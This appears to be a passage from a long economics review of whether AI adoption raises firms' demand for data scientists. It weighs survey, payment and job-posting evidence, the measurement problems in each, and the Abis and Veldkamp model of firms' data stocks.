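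If those firms had needed data scientists as much as earlier adopters did, data hiring should also have accelerated. Instead, growth in the official count slowed from 21 to 12 per cent a year, and Indeed's postings for data and analytics jobs fell by a tenth in the year to January 2026. The official count responds slowly, and a weak market for technology jobs could have hidden some extra demand. Still, the simplest explanation is that firms that adopt AI by subscription need few data scientists.

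### Do the industries that use AI most employ the most data staff?

If AI creates data jobs, the sectors that use it most should employ many data scientists for their size. The table shows AI use in three leading sectors and the number of data scientists at some of their main employers of data scientists in 2023. The AI use rates for information and finance come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the rate for professional services comes from Allen.

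| Sector | Firms using AI | Industries within it | Data scientists in those industries, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% (May 2026) | Software publishers | 8,080 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% (May 2026) | Insurance carriers | 11,590 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 33% (December 2025) | Computer systems design, management consulting, scientific research | 46,000 |

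In May 2026, the AI adoption rate was 19.8 per cent for all firms and about 14 per cent for retailers. The industries in the table employed about a third of American data scientists. Software publishers alone employed 4 per cent of them, even though the whole information sector has only 2.6 per cent of employment. So far, this is the pattern we would expect if AI adoption were raising demand for data scientists.

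It is weak evidence, mainly because there are so few sectors. With five sectors, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation above 0.88 or below -0.88 about one time in twenty. With 19 sectors, roughly the number in the BTOS, the threshold is still 0.46. More sectors would not remove the confounders, since software companies, insurers and consultancies also hold a lot of data.

The order of the sectors isn't stable either. In the winter of 2023–24, education had the third-highest rate of AI use, at 9.1 per cent, while finance and insurance ranked sixth, at 6.9 per cent. Yet the number of data scientists at insurance carriers had risen sharply by 2023. Insurers may have been using AI before most other financial firms, which the sector's rate could hide because it mostly reflects small firms such as brokers. The rise may also have had another cause. Distinguishing between these explanations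 requires data on individual firms.

### What firms did when they adopted AI

The Census Bureau has twice added extra questions about AI to the BTOS, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26. The first time, it asked firms that had used AI in the previous six months what they had changed in order to use it. Bonney and colleagues report these answers:

| Change | Share of AI-using firms |
|---|---|
| Trained existing staff | 20.8% |
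| Developed new workflows | 19.7% |
| Bought cloud services or storage | 12.4% |
| Changed how they collect or manage data | 8.0% |
| Used outside vendors or consultants | 7.8% |
| Hired new staff trained in AI | 2.0% |
| No change | 50.5% |

Over six months, 2 per cent of firms using AI hired new staff with AI skills, while ten times as many trained their existing staff. If about 5 per cent of America's 6 million firms were using AI, that is 6,000 firms hiring in six months, or 12,000 in a year. If each hired two people, that would be 24,000 hires a year, compared with an average annual rise of about 39,000 in the official count of data scientists. Many of the new staff were presumably engineers, or marketing people who knew how to use a chatbot, so the contribution to data jobs must be smaller. The survey answers are still compatible with AI adoption accounting for a noticeable part of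 the growth in data jobs, even though almost no adopters hired anyone for it.

More firms changed how they collect or manage data than hired AI staff. In the firms that changed their data practices, AI led to the change rather than the reverse.

Four in five firms that did not expect to use AI said it wasn't applicable to their business, and a shortage of skilled workers was not a common reason. This is weak evidence against the idea that a lack of data staff holds adoption back, although firms with no data staff may be the least likely to notice what AI could do for them.

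By the time of the second set of questions, generative AI had become widespread. Businesses that used AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Where workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing (85 per cent). None of these uses requires a firm to train a model on its own records. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most businesses using AI in the state, where adoption closely tracks the national average, had made no operational changes. Among those that had, new workflows and staff training were again the most common changes.

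The Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the second round, 95.7 per cent of AI users reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. The first-round results were almost identical. These answers can't show what happened to data jobs, because a company that replaces three clerks with three data analysts has the same number of employees as before. The answers also depend on managers knowing what would have happened without AI, which Goldschlag expects to become harder the longer firms use it.

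### What finance chiefs expect

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, come closer to measuring data jobs. Around the end of 2025 they questioned 734 American finance executives, mostly through a survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Each executive divided the firm's workforce into four groups for 2025, 2026 and 2028: routine and clerical, skilled technical, creative and managerial, and other. The examples given for skilled technical roles were engineers, data analysts and scientists.

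The executives expected the routine and clerical share to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, mostly at large firms. They expected the skilled technical share to rise, mostly at small firms, partly offsetting that fall. In their written answers, they often said that AI would improve technical work.

This suggests that finance chiefs see AI as a complement to technical staff in general. It does not show whether they see AI as a complement to data analysts in particular, since AI could raise demand for engineers while taking over much of an analyst's work. Baslandze and colleagues point out that current AI can do data analysis.

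The technical share of a firm's workforce can also rise without any new technical jobs. If a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them technical, and cuts five clerks, the technical share rises from 20 to 21 per cent (20/95).

The firms' budgets suggest limited hiring, at least by small firms. Among those with fewer than 500 employees, the median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $12,500, about a tenth of one data scientist's average salary. Most of it was for subscriptions, services and training. At larger firms the median was $300,000, and more of the money went to hardware and in-house development. (Firms may not count the salaries of their data staff as AI spending, so these figures could understate what they spend on people.)

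Firms have become fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI. Early in 2024 they expected an adoption rate of 6.6 per cent by that autumn, and the actual rate was about 5.7 per cent. By late 2025 the forecasts were close, with just over 20 per cent of businesses expecting to use AI within six months and just over 21 per cent doing so, according to TechInformed's report on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

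Firms' predictions about jobs have been less accurate. In the winter of 2023–24, 6.5 per cent of firms that planned to use AI expected it to increase their employment within six months, and 6.1 per cent expected a decrease. Both figures were more than double the shares of AI users that reported such changes over the previous six months. Two years later, the shares reporting an increase and a decrease had both fallen slightly. Yotzov and colleagues found a similar gap between expectations and experience among executives in four countries. Nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity in the past three years, but on average they expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent.

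## Comparisons of firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Surveys of AI adoption show how many firms use AI but rarely whom they employ, so researchers have linked records of individual firms' AI use to records of their staff and job advertisements. Many of these studies are circular because they define adopters as firms that employ or advertise for people with AI skills. Suppose one retailer hires a data scientist to build a sales forecast, while another buys the same forecast from a software company and hires nobody. Both use AI, but only the first counts as an adopter. A study that uses this definition will find that adopters hire data scientists, because it classifies firms as adopters when they hire them.

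### How hiring enters the measure of adoption

Indeed Hiring Lab counts an American firm as an AI adopter if at least one of the firm's job postings mentions AI. Because the Lab's AI keywords include "data science", a firm can be counted as an adopter for a single data scientist posting.

The definition is also more likely to count firms as adopters if they post many job ads. If, hypothetically, each posting had a 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning AI, a firm with 10 postings would have a 5 per cent chance of being counted as an adopter and a firm with 500 would have a 92 per cent chance, even if the two used AI equally. In 2025, the share of firms counted as adopters rose steeply with the number of postings, from 1.3 per cent of the third with the fewest to 11.1 per cent of the third with the most and half of the top 1 per cent. Larger firms also report more AI use to the Census Bureau, so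 part of this pattern reflects real differences in AI use. But the definition misses most firms that use AI. In November 2025 it identified 5.7 per cent of firms as adopters, while about 17 per cent told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

The common measures differ in how far they depend on hiring. The table runs from the most independent to the least.

| Measure | A firm is an adopter if | How data staff can distort the result |
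|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | it reports using AI | Respondents may count ordinary data analysis as AI |
| Spending and licence records | it pays for an AI product | Firms whose data staff build AI with free software look like non-adopters |
| Résumés | its employees list AI work or skills | Data scientists who use machine learning count as AI staff |
| Job postings | it advertises for AI skills | One advertisement can count both as adoption and as data hiring |

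Surveys rank above spending records because they can cover AI that a firm builds as well as AI that it buys. Some research doesn't separate data skills from AI skills. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Jensen and Schneider, which found that firms that advertised for more digital skills, especially in data science and AI, later increased their total employment. That result can't show whether the data skills or the AI skills mattered.

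Even a perfectly independent yes-or-no measure of AI adoption would not show what a firm uses AI for or whether it bought or built it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) argues that researchers should study individual AI applications, because one firm may buy some and build others. Of the 44 recent firm-level studies it reviews, only four recorded what the AI was for. One of its examples also suggests that bought AI can still require data work. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG added its own records of past software migrations to an off-the-shelf assistant from the software company SAP. KPMG trained no model, but its staff had to work out which of three million documents were worth including, and a spending record would show the purchase without that work.

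### Did the staff or the AI come first?

French data give unusually good evidence on the order of events in the period of predictive machine learning. *Human after all* (Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues, 2025) links an official survey of about 9,000 firms with ten or more employees to payroll records that give each worker's occupation. In the survey, 11 per cent of firms reported using software or equipment containing AI in 2018. "ICT engineers", a French category of senior computing staff, made up 6.0 per cent of the workforce at AI users and 1.5 per cent at other firms. Other engineers made up about 4.2 per cent at both.

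The gap of 4.5 percentage points cannot be read simply as the effect of AI, because Fontanelli and colleagues found a gap between the same firms in 2010, before AI was common in French business. In that year, the future AI users already had a share of ICT engineers about 3 points higher than other firms in their industries, and the two groups followed similar trends until 2018. AI therefore seems to have spread to firms that already had the engineers, and there is no sign that it had led those firms to add many more by 2018.

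They then estimated how much ICT engineers contributed to adoption. They used only the part of each firm's 2018 staffing that its 2011 staffing predicted, to exclude any effect of AI on staffing. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of ICT engineers raised the probability of using AI by about 1.5 points, and no other occupation had a clear effect. The link appeared both in firms that bought AI and in firms that built it.

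This method assumes that the engineers a firm employed in 2011 affected its AI use in 2018 only through the engineers it employed in 2018. The assumption fails if, for example, a large customer database led the firm to employ engineers in 2011 and also made AI worthwhile in 2018. The study controls for fast broadband, online sales and two kinds of business software that collect records, but none of these measures how much data a firm held. ICT engineers are also a much broader group than data scientists. And because the survey gave "decision support" as an example of AI, a firm might have counted good dashboards as AI.

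American evidence points in both directions. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, studied listed companies outside the technology sector and measured AI investment as the share of employees whose résumés showed AI work. Companies that had more staff with doctorates or with degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2010 invested more in AI over the next eight years. For the effect of AI on staffing, they estimated

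change in a group's share of staff = β × change in AI workers' share of staff + industry effects + 2010 characteristics + error

with both changes running from 2010 to 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in the AI share, roughly the typical difference between companies, went with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the share of staff with STEM degrees. These companies' job ads also asked for more data analysis and IT skills.

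The skills result is partly circular because Burning Glass, which supplied the ads, classifies machine learning under "Analysis". A company that recruits machine learning specialists therefore raises both its AI investment and its apparent demand for data analysis. The result for STEM staff is more reliable, since it barely changed when Babina and colleagues excluded AI workers.

They also used an instrument, something that affects adoption but has no other connection with the outcome. Like Hampole and colleagues, they used companies' links to universities, specifically those with strong AI research. They controlled for links to universities strong in computer science generally, which reduces the risk that the instrument also captures a supply of data scientists. The estimated effect on STEM staff was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI and technical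 staff grew together is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI caused the growth in staff.

### What happened to jobs outside the AI team

Some researchers avoid the overlap between AI adoption and AI hiring by excluding ads that ask for AI skills and studying the rest. Their results conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues found that American workplaces whose tasks were more exposed to AI reduced their hiring for non-AI jobs. Hampole and colleagues note that any effect on employment in whole occupations and industries was too small to detect.

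In *AI Adoption and Firm Demand for Workers and Skills*, Mason, Chen and Evans (2024) found the reverse in Australia. They classified 258 of 3,539 firms as adopters because each had posted at least one job ad asking for AI skills from 2016 to 2019. Between that period and 2020–23, the number of non-AI job ads grew 24 per cent more at adopters than at non-adopters, after controls for size, industry and location. The margin of error puts this difference between about 14 and 35 per cent.

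It is unclear whether this is an effect of AI. The threshold for adoption was very low, and the average adopter had posted only two AI ads in four years. Mason and colleagues compared only two periods, so they couldn't check whether adopters had already been growing faster. They acknowledge that adopters may have taken business from their rivals, in which case the extra ads would not mean more jobs in total.

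Dropping AI ads causes a further problem for a study of data jobs. Suppose a firm advertised for an analyst with SQL skills in 2018 and for one with SQL and machine learning skills in 2021. The second ad counts as an AI ad, so the firm's non-AI ads fall by one even though it still wants an analyst. Mason and colleagues suggest that such changes help explain the decline that Acemoglu and colleagues found. Mason's team saw the strongest shift towards AI skills in IT occupations.

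Hampole and colleagues used résumés from 2010 to 2023 to identify the staff who built AI at each firm and what they had built, then compared each AI application with the tasks in every occupation. When a firm's AI was one standard deviation closer to a task, the firm's later job ads mentioned the related skills about 2 per cent less. When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI was one standard deviation higher, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years. The share rose by about 7.5 per cent when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

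Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the loss. After allowing for this growth, Hampole and colleagues estimate that business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 per cent of their employment share over five years. This estimate doesn't cover data scientists, because the American classification places them with computer and mathematical occupations, but the same mechanism could apply to data work.

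### Payments and licences in the generative AI period

Payment records avoid the circularity. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked spending records from Ramp, a payment-card company, to staff records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Each of the three works for Ramp or Revelio. The data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. The top third of adopters by spending per employee averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the rest about $3.

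The table shows average changes over the two years after adoption, relative to firms with similar AI spending that adopted later. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | High spenders | Low spenders |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | +10.2%* | −0.6% |
| Engineers | +7.3%* | −0.4% |
| Scientists | +5.6%* | +3.2% |
| Engineers' share of staff (percentage points) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
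| Scientists' share of staff (percentage points) | +0.3 | +0.3* |

"Scientists" is a broad category that presumably includes data scientists and laboratory researchers. High spenders employed more engineers and scientists, but also more salespeople and administrators, and neither technical group clearly increased its share of the workforce. This pattern looks more like whole companies expanding than AI creating a particular need for data work. The rise in the scientists' share at low spenders fits the AI explanation better, but it is only about a third of a percentage point. Kharazian and colleagues also tested more than a dozen kinds of staff, so a few results would appear significant by chance.

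The percentages for scientists are also hard to interpret, because high spenders had only 27 employees on average and many probably had no scientists. To keep those firms in the sample, the study analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of scientists, which rises by 0.69 when a firm goes from no scientists to one. The estimated effect for high spenders, 0.054, could therefore come from about one firm in 13 hiring its first scientist, with no change at the others.

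Firms that adopted AI already differed from firms that never did before they bought any. Their median growth over the previous year was 6.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent at firms that never adopted. Engineers made up 27 per cent of their staff, compared with 19 per cent, and 34 per cent had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5 per cent. For this reason, Kharazian and colleagues prefer to compare adopters with firms that adopted later. If they had used firms that never adopted, the estimated rise in engineers at high spenders would have been about 14 per cent, nearly double the estimate based on later adopters. Even so, high spenders' total headcount already differed from that of later adopters in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption. A start-up that raises money may buy AI and recruit in the same month, and comparing it with a start-up that raises money a year later would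 make the hiring look like a result of the AI.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used the timing of contract reviews to separate firms' purchases of an AI tool from their hiring plans. They studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code, at 5,414 firms that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and managing code. (Dillon works for Microsoft.) GitHub reviews its contracts with these firms on a regular schedule, and the dates were set before it began selling Copilot to large organisations in January 2023. Firms with early reviews therefore had an early occasion to buy Copilot, whatever their hiring plans. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

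Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's effect on hiring by dividing the effect of a review on hiring by its effect on adoption. If hiring were 6 per cent lower at firms that had a review (an invented figure), and the review caused only 20 in every 100 firms to adopt, the fall at those 20 firms would be 6/0.2 = 30 per cent. Their actual estimate is that technical hiring fell by 29 per cent after a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. The decline was in the hiring of junior staff for jobs with a lot of coding, and firms did not lose more of their existing staff.

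Ordinary methods, even with firm fixed effects, gave contradictory results on the same data. AI appeared to destroy technical jobs when the outcome was hires and to create them when it was headcount. When Raymond and Dillon followed firms around the month of adoption, technical hiring fell by 5.1 per cent but technical headcount rose by 1.8 per cent. When they compared adopters and non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release, hiring fell by 10.1 per cent and headcount rose by 6.7 per cent. Adopters had recruited heavily in 2021 and slowed in 2022, before Copilot was available to them.

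Raymond and Dillon count data engineers among technical roles, but not data scientists or analysts. Data scientists and analysts also write code, so the result may well extend to a junior analyst who spends most of the day writing queries, though the study did not test this. The study is still the most convincing of these firm comparisons, and it suggests that generative AI can reduce a firm's demand for technical recruits. It doesn't necessarily contradict the growth at Ramp's high spenders, because those were mostly small, growing firms, while Raymond and Dillon's firms had more than 8,000 employees and were 47 years old on average.

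A fall of 16 hires a quarter at a firm with 8,000 staff is 0.2 per cent of its workforce, too small to notice in total headcount. Such a fall is therefore compatible with *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which finds no large-scale contraction in headcount among America's largest listed companies between 2016 and 2025.

### A regression on job postings

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, tested whether postings changed after adoption, using American data from September 2023 to November 2025. Both work at the Federal Reserve Board. Their equation is

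y(i,t) = α + β × adoption(i,t−k) + γX(i) + month effect(t) + ε(i,t)

where y is the logarithm of firm i's new postings in month t, and k is a lag of 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. X stands for stable characteristics, the month effect removes shocks common to all firms, and ε is everything else. They measured adoption in two ways. One was the BTOS adoption rate in the firm's industry, with fixed effects for industry and state. The other was the share of the firm's own earlier postings that asked for AI or machine learning, with firm fixed effects.

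| Estimate of β, by lag | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry uses AI | 0.341 | 0.286 | −0.032 | 0.494 |
| Industry plans to use AI | 0.551* | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Firm asks for AI skills, all firms | 0.082* | 0.056* | 0.028* | −0.0002 |
| Firm asks for AI skills, large firms | 0.210* | 0.157* | 0.072* | 0.015 |

Only one of the eight industry estimates is statistically significant. If AI had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one estimate being significant at the 5% level would be about a third (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

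The coefficients are for a rise in adoption from zero to 100 per cent, so they need scaling to the actual level of adoption. On average, 1.6 per cent of a firm's postings asked for AI skills. The largest estimate for all firms therefore implies 0.082 × 1.6 per cent, or about 0.13 per cent more postings. Liu and Webber call this a precisely estimated null.

The industry estimates are much less precise. At an adoption rate of about 10 per cent, the coefficient of 0.341 implies 3.4 per cent more postings, with a margin of error from a 0.7 per cent fall to a 7.5 per cent rise. The results using the independent measure of adoption are therefore consistent with a moderate effect, but the precise result comes from the circular measure.

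The firm estimates also fall to zero within a year. If AI had permanently raised a firm's need for staff, the estimates should have lasted. Bursts of recruitment would produce the pattern in the table, because a firm that advertises for AI staff this month will probably be filling other jobs next month too. Liu and Webber think the relationship probably reflects the kind of firm that invests in AI rather than an effect of AI.

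The main limitation for data jobs is that Liu and Webber measure all postings together. Data scientists account for roughly one in every thousand American postings on Indeed, so if AI had doubled their postings and changed nothing else, the total would have risen by about 0.1 per cent. That is less than the estimate they treat as zero. Their result is evidence against a general collapse or boom in hiring, but it is compatible with a large effect on data scientists in either direction.

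### What the statistical methods remove

These studies rely on a few standard methods, and each leaves some explanations open.

| Method | What it deals with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed effects | Stable differences between firms | Changes near the time of adoption, such as new funding or a new database |
| Month effects | Shocks that hit all firms equally | Shocks that hit adopters harder, such as the slump in technology hiring in 2022 |
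| Lags | Hiring that came before adoption | Anything that causes adoption first and hiring later |
| Leads | Differences that existed before adoption, which they expose but don't remove | Causes that arrive in the same month as adoption |
| Instruments | Confounders and reverse causation, if the instrument is valid | Any other route from the instrument to hiring |

A lead is a firm's future adoption, added to the regression. AI that a firm adopts next year can't do any work this year, so if next year's adoption predicts this year's hiring, adopters already differed from other firms before adopting. For data staff, though, the result would be ambiguous, because the firm may have been hiring people to build the AI. Leads would still have been a useful addition to the lags that Liu and Webber used.

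An estimate based on an instrument also applies only to the firms that the instrument led to adopt. The fall of 29 per cent is therefore for firms that bought Copilot because a review was due, and not for firms that would have bought it on the first day anyway, perhaps because they had the most to gain.

### The regression the question needs

None of these studies has data scientists or analysts as its outcome. A regression that did could take this form:

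expected data postings(i,t) = exp[ firm effect(i) + industry-by-month effect + Σ b(k) × A(k,i,t) + g × D(i,t−12) + s × S(i,t−12) ]

A(k,i,t) is 1 if firm i adopted AI exactly k months before month t, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k are the leads, which cover the months before adoption. D and S are the logarithms of the firm's data and sales a year earlier. The industry-by-month effect removes any shock that all firms in one industry share. The model uses an exponential form because most firms post no data jobs in most months, and zero has no logarithm. If b(12) is 0.1, firms have about 10 per cent more data postings a year after adopting AI than they would have had if they had not adopted it.

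The details matter as much as the formula:

- **Outcome.** Researchers should count ads for data scientists and data analysts separately, by their titles and duties, whether or not they mention AI. Otherwise an ad would enter or leave the count when its wording changed.
- **Adoption.** The measure should come from a survey or payment records, with AI that the firm built kept apart from AI that it bought.
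- **Data and sales.** AI may itself increase both. Figures from a year earlier reduce this problem for the first year but not for later ones, so the results should appear with and without these controls.
- **A comparison occupation.** Running the same regression on ads for accountants would show whether the whole firm was expanding.

Raymond and Dillon already have much of what such a study requires: adoption records, review dates and monthly staff numbers by role. They lack a measure of how much data each firm holds. This matters less if review dates are unrelated to the amount of data, because firms with early and late reviews would then hold similar amounts on average. They did find that firms with early reviews were somewhat larger, but their results hardly changed when they allowed for size.

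Sample size would be a problem in comparisons of smaller firms. At the national rate of about 1.7 data scientists per thousand workers, the 21,559 firms in the Ramp data would employ around 4,000 data scientists, or about one for every five firms. Technology-minded firms probably employ more, but an effect of 5 or 10 per cent would still be hard to detect.

### How much of the growth could adopters explain?

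Even a reliable estimate of the effect on adopters wouldn't show how much of the national growth in data jobs AI caused. That also depends on how many data staff the adopters had to begin with. Let w be their share of all data jobs at the start, a the growth rate of data jobs at adopters and n the growth rate at other firms. If adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as everyone else, then

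share of growth due to AI = w × (a − n) ÷ [w × a + (1 − w) × n]

The relevant share is the adopters' extra growth divided by the total growth in data jobs. In an invented example, there are 1,000 data jobs, 400 of them at adopters. Data jobs grow by 80 per cent at adopters and 50 per cent at other firms, which adds 320 and 300 jobs. Adopters account for more than half of the 620 new jobs, but they would have added 200 jobs at the other firms' rate. Their extra growth is therefore 120 jobs, or 19 per cent of all the new jobs.

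For the strong form of the AI explanation to be true, that share must exceed one half. If data jobs are growing at both groups of firms, the formula then simplifies to

a ÷ n > (1 + w) ÷ w

Data jobs would have to grow more than 3.5 times as fast at adopters as at other firms if w is 40 per cent, and more than six times as fast if w is 20 per cent.

The effects in the studies above are far smaller than this. The number of American data scientists rose by 148 per cent in official figures between 2021 and 2025. As a rough illustration, assume that the 24 per cent advantage Mason and colleagues found for adopters' non-AI ads applied to these jobs, and that adopters employed half of the data scientists at the start. Employment would then have grown by about 175 per cent at adopters and 121 per cent at other firms, and the adopters' extra growth would explain 18 per cent of the total. The true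 effect on data scientists could be larger than the effect on other staff, and recoding inflated the official figure. But an advantage of 10 or 20 per cent can't explain most of the growth in an occupation that more than doubled.

The formula overstates AI's share if adopters would have grown faster even without AI, or if they recruit from other firms. If 50 of the new jobs in the invented example moved from non-adopters to adopters, the total would still be 620, but growth would be 92.5 per cent at adopters and about 42 per cent elsewhere. The share the formula assigns to AI would rise from 19 to 33 per cent.

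The comparison understates AI's share if many of the firms counted as non-adopters use AI, because AI then raises n as well as a. This error could be large in studies that rely on job postings, because Indeed's definition identifies only about a third as many adopters as the Census Bureau's survey.

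## Evidence on firms' access to data

To separate AI's effect on hiring from the effect of data, researchers need to know how much data each firm holds. Walden (2024) explains in *Does the Rise of AI Compare to the Industrial Revolution?* that accounting rules generally don't require firms to report what their data is worth.

### How to measure a firm's data

The most direct measure of a firm's access to data is how many gigabytes it stores. Cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet, record this for billing. But a gigabyte of security-camera footage that nobody watches counts as much as a gigabyte of customer records, and their records leave out data the firm keeps on its own machines.

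Cloud spending is a rougher measure because it mixes storage with computing and changes whenever prices do. It can also be a result of AI adoption, since about one in eight AI users in the Census Bureau's survey had bought cloud services or storage in order to use AI. Müller, Fay and vom Brocke, in *The Effect of Big Data and Analytics on Firm Performance*, recorded which data and analytics systems 814 companies owned between 2008 and 2014. This measure doesn't depend on hiring, though a company can own an expensive system and keep little data in it.

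Other measures use the number of people who work with data, or their pay. Firms seldom sell their data at an observable price, so statistical offices that value data as a national asset mainly add up the costs of producing it, most of which are wages.

A measure of data investment based on the pay of data staff can't explain demand for those staff. Suppose a statistical office values a firm's yearly investment in data at the pay of its data staff plus 50 per cent for other costs. A firm with ten data staff on £60,000 each then invests £900,000. If it hires two more at the same pay, its measured investment rises by 20 per cent to £1.08 million, in line with its data staff, even if the new recruits produce nothing. A 10 per cent pay rise would also raise measured investment by 10 per cent. A regression of data staff on this measure would fit well, but it would show only that the measure includes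 their pay.

### Analytics before AI

American factories greatly increased their use of data before many firms had AI. Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2017), in *Data-Driven Decision Making in Action*, studied whether factories tracked data and used it to guide decisions. For example, a plant might record its scrap rate every day and adjust a machine when the rate rises, which doesn't require machine learning.

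In a Census Bureau survey that targeted roughly 50,000 plants, the share using data-driven decision-making rose from 11 per cent in 2005 to 30 per cent in 2010, according to the researchers' summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In 2016–18, 3.2 per cent of American firms used AI. The survey covered plants rather than firms, but the gap is large enough to show that a great deal of data use spread without AI.

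The 2005 figure is less reliable than the 2010 one because the survey took place only once, in 2010, and asked respondents to recall what their plant had done five years earlier. A manager who is proud of the plant's progress may remember 2005 as more primitive than it was. To study performance, Brynjolfsson and McElheran compared each plant with itself in the two years, which controlled for stable differences between plants. They also needed older production records for each plant, which cut the sample from about 34,000 plants to 18,000.

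The survey doesn't show how many analysts these plants hired, and a supervisor can read a scrap rate off a screen without an analyst. The plants that used data were also the kind that later took up AI. *Data in Action*, a companion paper, reports that larger and older plants belonging to firms with several sites started using data earlier.

Firms had a financial reason to make such changes. *Strength in Numbers* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, 2011) surveyed 179 large listed companies and found output and productivity 5 to 6 per cent higher at those that based decisions on data. Its definition of data-based decision-making covered business analytics in general. The later factory survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covered predictive analytics, a separate practice that can include machine learning, so it is less useful as evidence of data use without AI.

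*Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2014) comes closer to measuring staff, using the skills that people list on LinkedIn to count each firm's workers who knew Hadoop and related tools. Hadoop is software that stores and processes very large data sets across many computers. Firms can run machine learning on data held in Hadoop, but the software itself isn't AI.

Between 2006 and 2011, investment in Hadoop was associated with 3 per cent faster productivity growth, but only at firms that held a lot of data and were in labour markets where other firms' investments had already helped to create a pool of people with the right skills. Sears, the American retailer, adopted Hadoop early and struggled at first because so few people knew how to use it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Be Where the IT Talent Already Is*.

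This supports the idea that data makes technical staff more valuable even without AI. In a later brief, Tambe (2016) writes that records of web browsing, phone use and social media had often outgrown the technology for analysing them. But the earlier study can't show that data caused the hiring, because it measures investment by the number of skilled workers. Many of those workers were probably engineers, who fall outside the data occupations.

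### Estimating data from hiring

Abis and Veldkamp separate AI from older methods within the same firms. They chose American investment management because it adopted AI early and because its main product is knowledge, in the form of forecasts and portfolios. In their model, a firm can produce knowledge in two ways:

AI: K₁ = A₁ × D^α × L₁^(1−α)

Conventional methods: K₂ = A₂ × D^γ × L₂^(1−γ)

Here L₁ is the number of analysts with AI skills, L₂ is the number of conventional analysts, and A₁ and A₂ are productivity. Both kinds of analyst use the same organised data, D, which data managers build up:

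D next month = (1 − δ) × D this month + M^(1−φ)

M is the number of data managers and δ is the share of the data that loses its value each month. The exponent φ makes each extra manager add less new data than the last. With the main estimate of φ, 0.453, doubling the number of managers increases new data by only about 46 per cent (2^(1−0.453) ≈ 1.46).

Nobody outside the firm can observe K or D, so Abis and Veldkamp worked backwards from hiring and pay:

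1. They sorted 308,600 job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 into data managers, AI analysts and conventional analysts, according to which group's keywords appeared most often in the full text.
2. They turned advertisements into staff. Each month they subtracted the share of workers who normally leave and added the share of vacancies that normally lead to a hire, using official rates for both. They started every firm at zero in 2010 and used only the results from 2015 onwards.
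3. They took average pay from 11,041 salary reports on the website PayScale. AI analysts earned $26,333 a year more than conventional analysts.
4. They searched for the exponents, and the average starting stock of data, that best fitted 33,392 monthly observations of firms.

The last step assumes that firms maximise their value. A firm then hires AI analysts until their total pay equals a fraction 1 − α of the knowledge they produce, and conventional analysts until theirs equals 1 − γ. The same reasoning gives the stock of data that would make the firm's hiring worthwhile:

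D = [α/(1−α) × AI analysts' pay + γ/(1−γ) × conventional analysts' pay] × (1−φ)/(r − 1 + δ) ÷ (M^φ × a data manager's wage)

where r is 1 plus the monthly interest rate. If firms hold more data for each dollar they pay AI analysts than for each dollar they pay conventional ones, α must be larger than γ.

The results depend heavily on how fast data loses its value:

| | δ = 1% a month | δ = 3% a month | δ = 10% a month |
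|---|---|---|---|
| α (AI) | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| γ (conventional methods) | 0.690 | 0.816 | 0.640 |
| Labour's share with AI | 8.4% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| Labour's share with conventional methods | 31.0% | 18.4% | 36.0% |

The middle column is the main result. Abis and Veldkamp kept the reported 5 per cent decline in labour's share of income when they published the study in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2024. The decline is 5 percentage points, more than a quarter of what analysts had received from each dollar of knowledge. They consider depreciation of 1 to 3 per cent the most realistic, and at 1 per cent the decline is 23 percentage points. A simpler regression on the firms that employed all three kinds of worker gives estimates of 0.846 and 0.819, and the gap between them is about half that in the main estimate.

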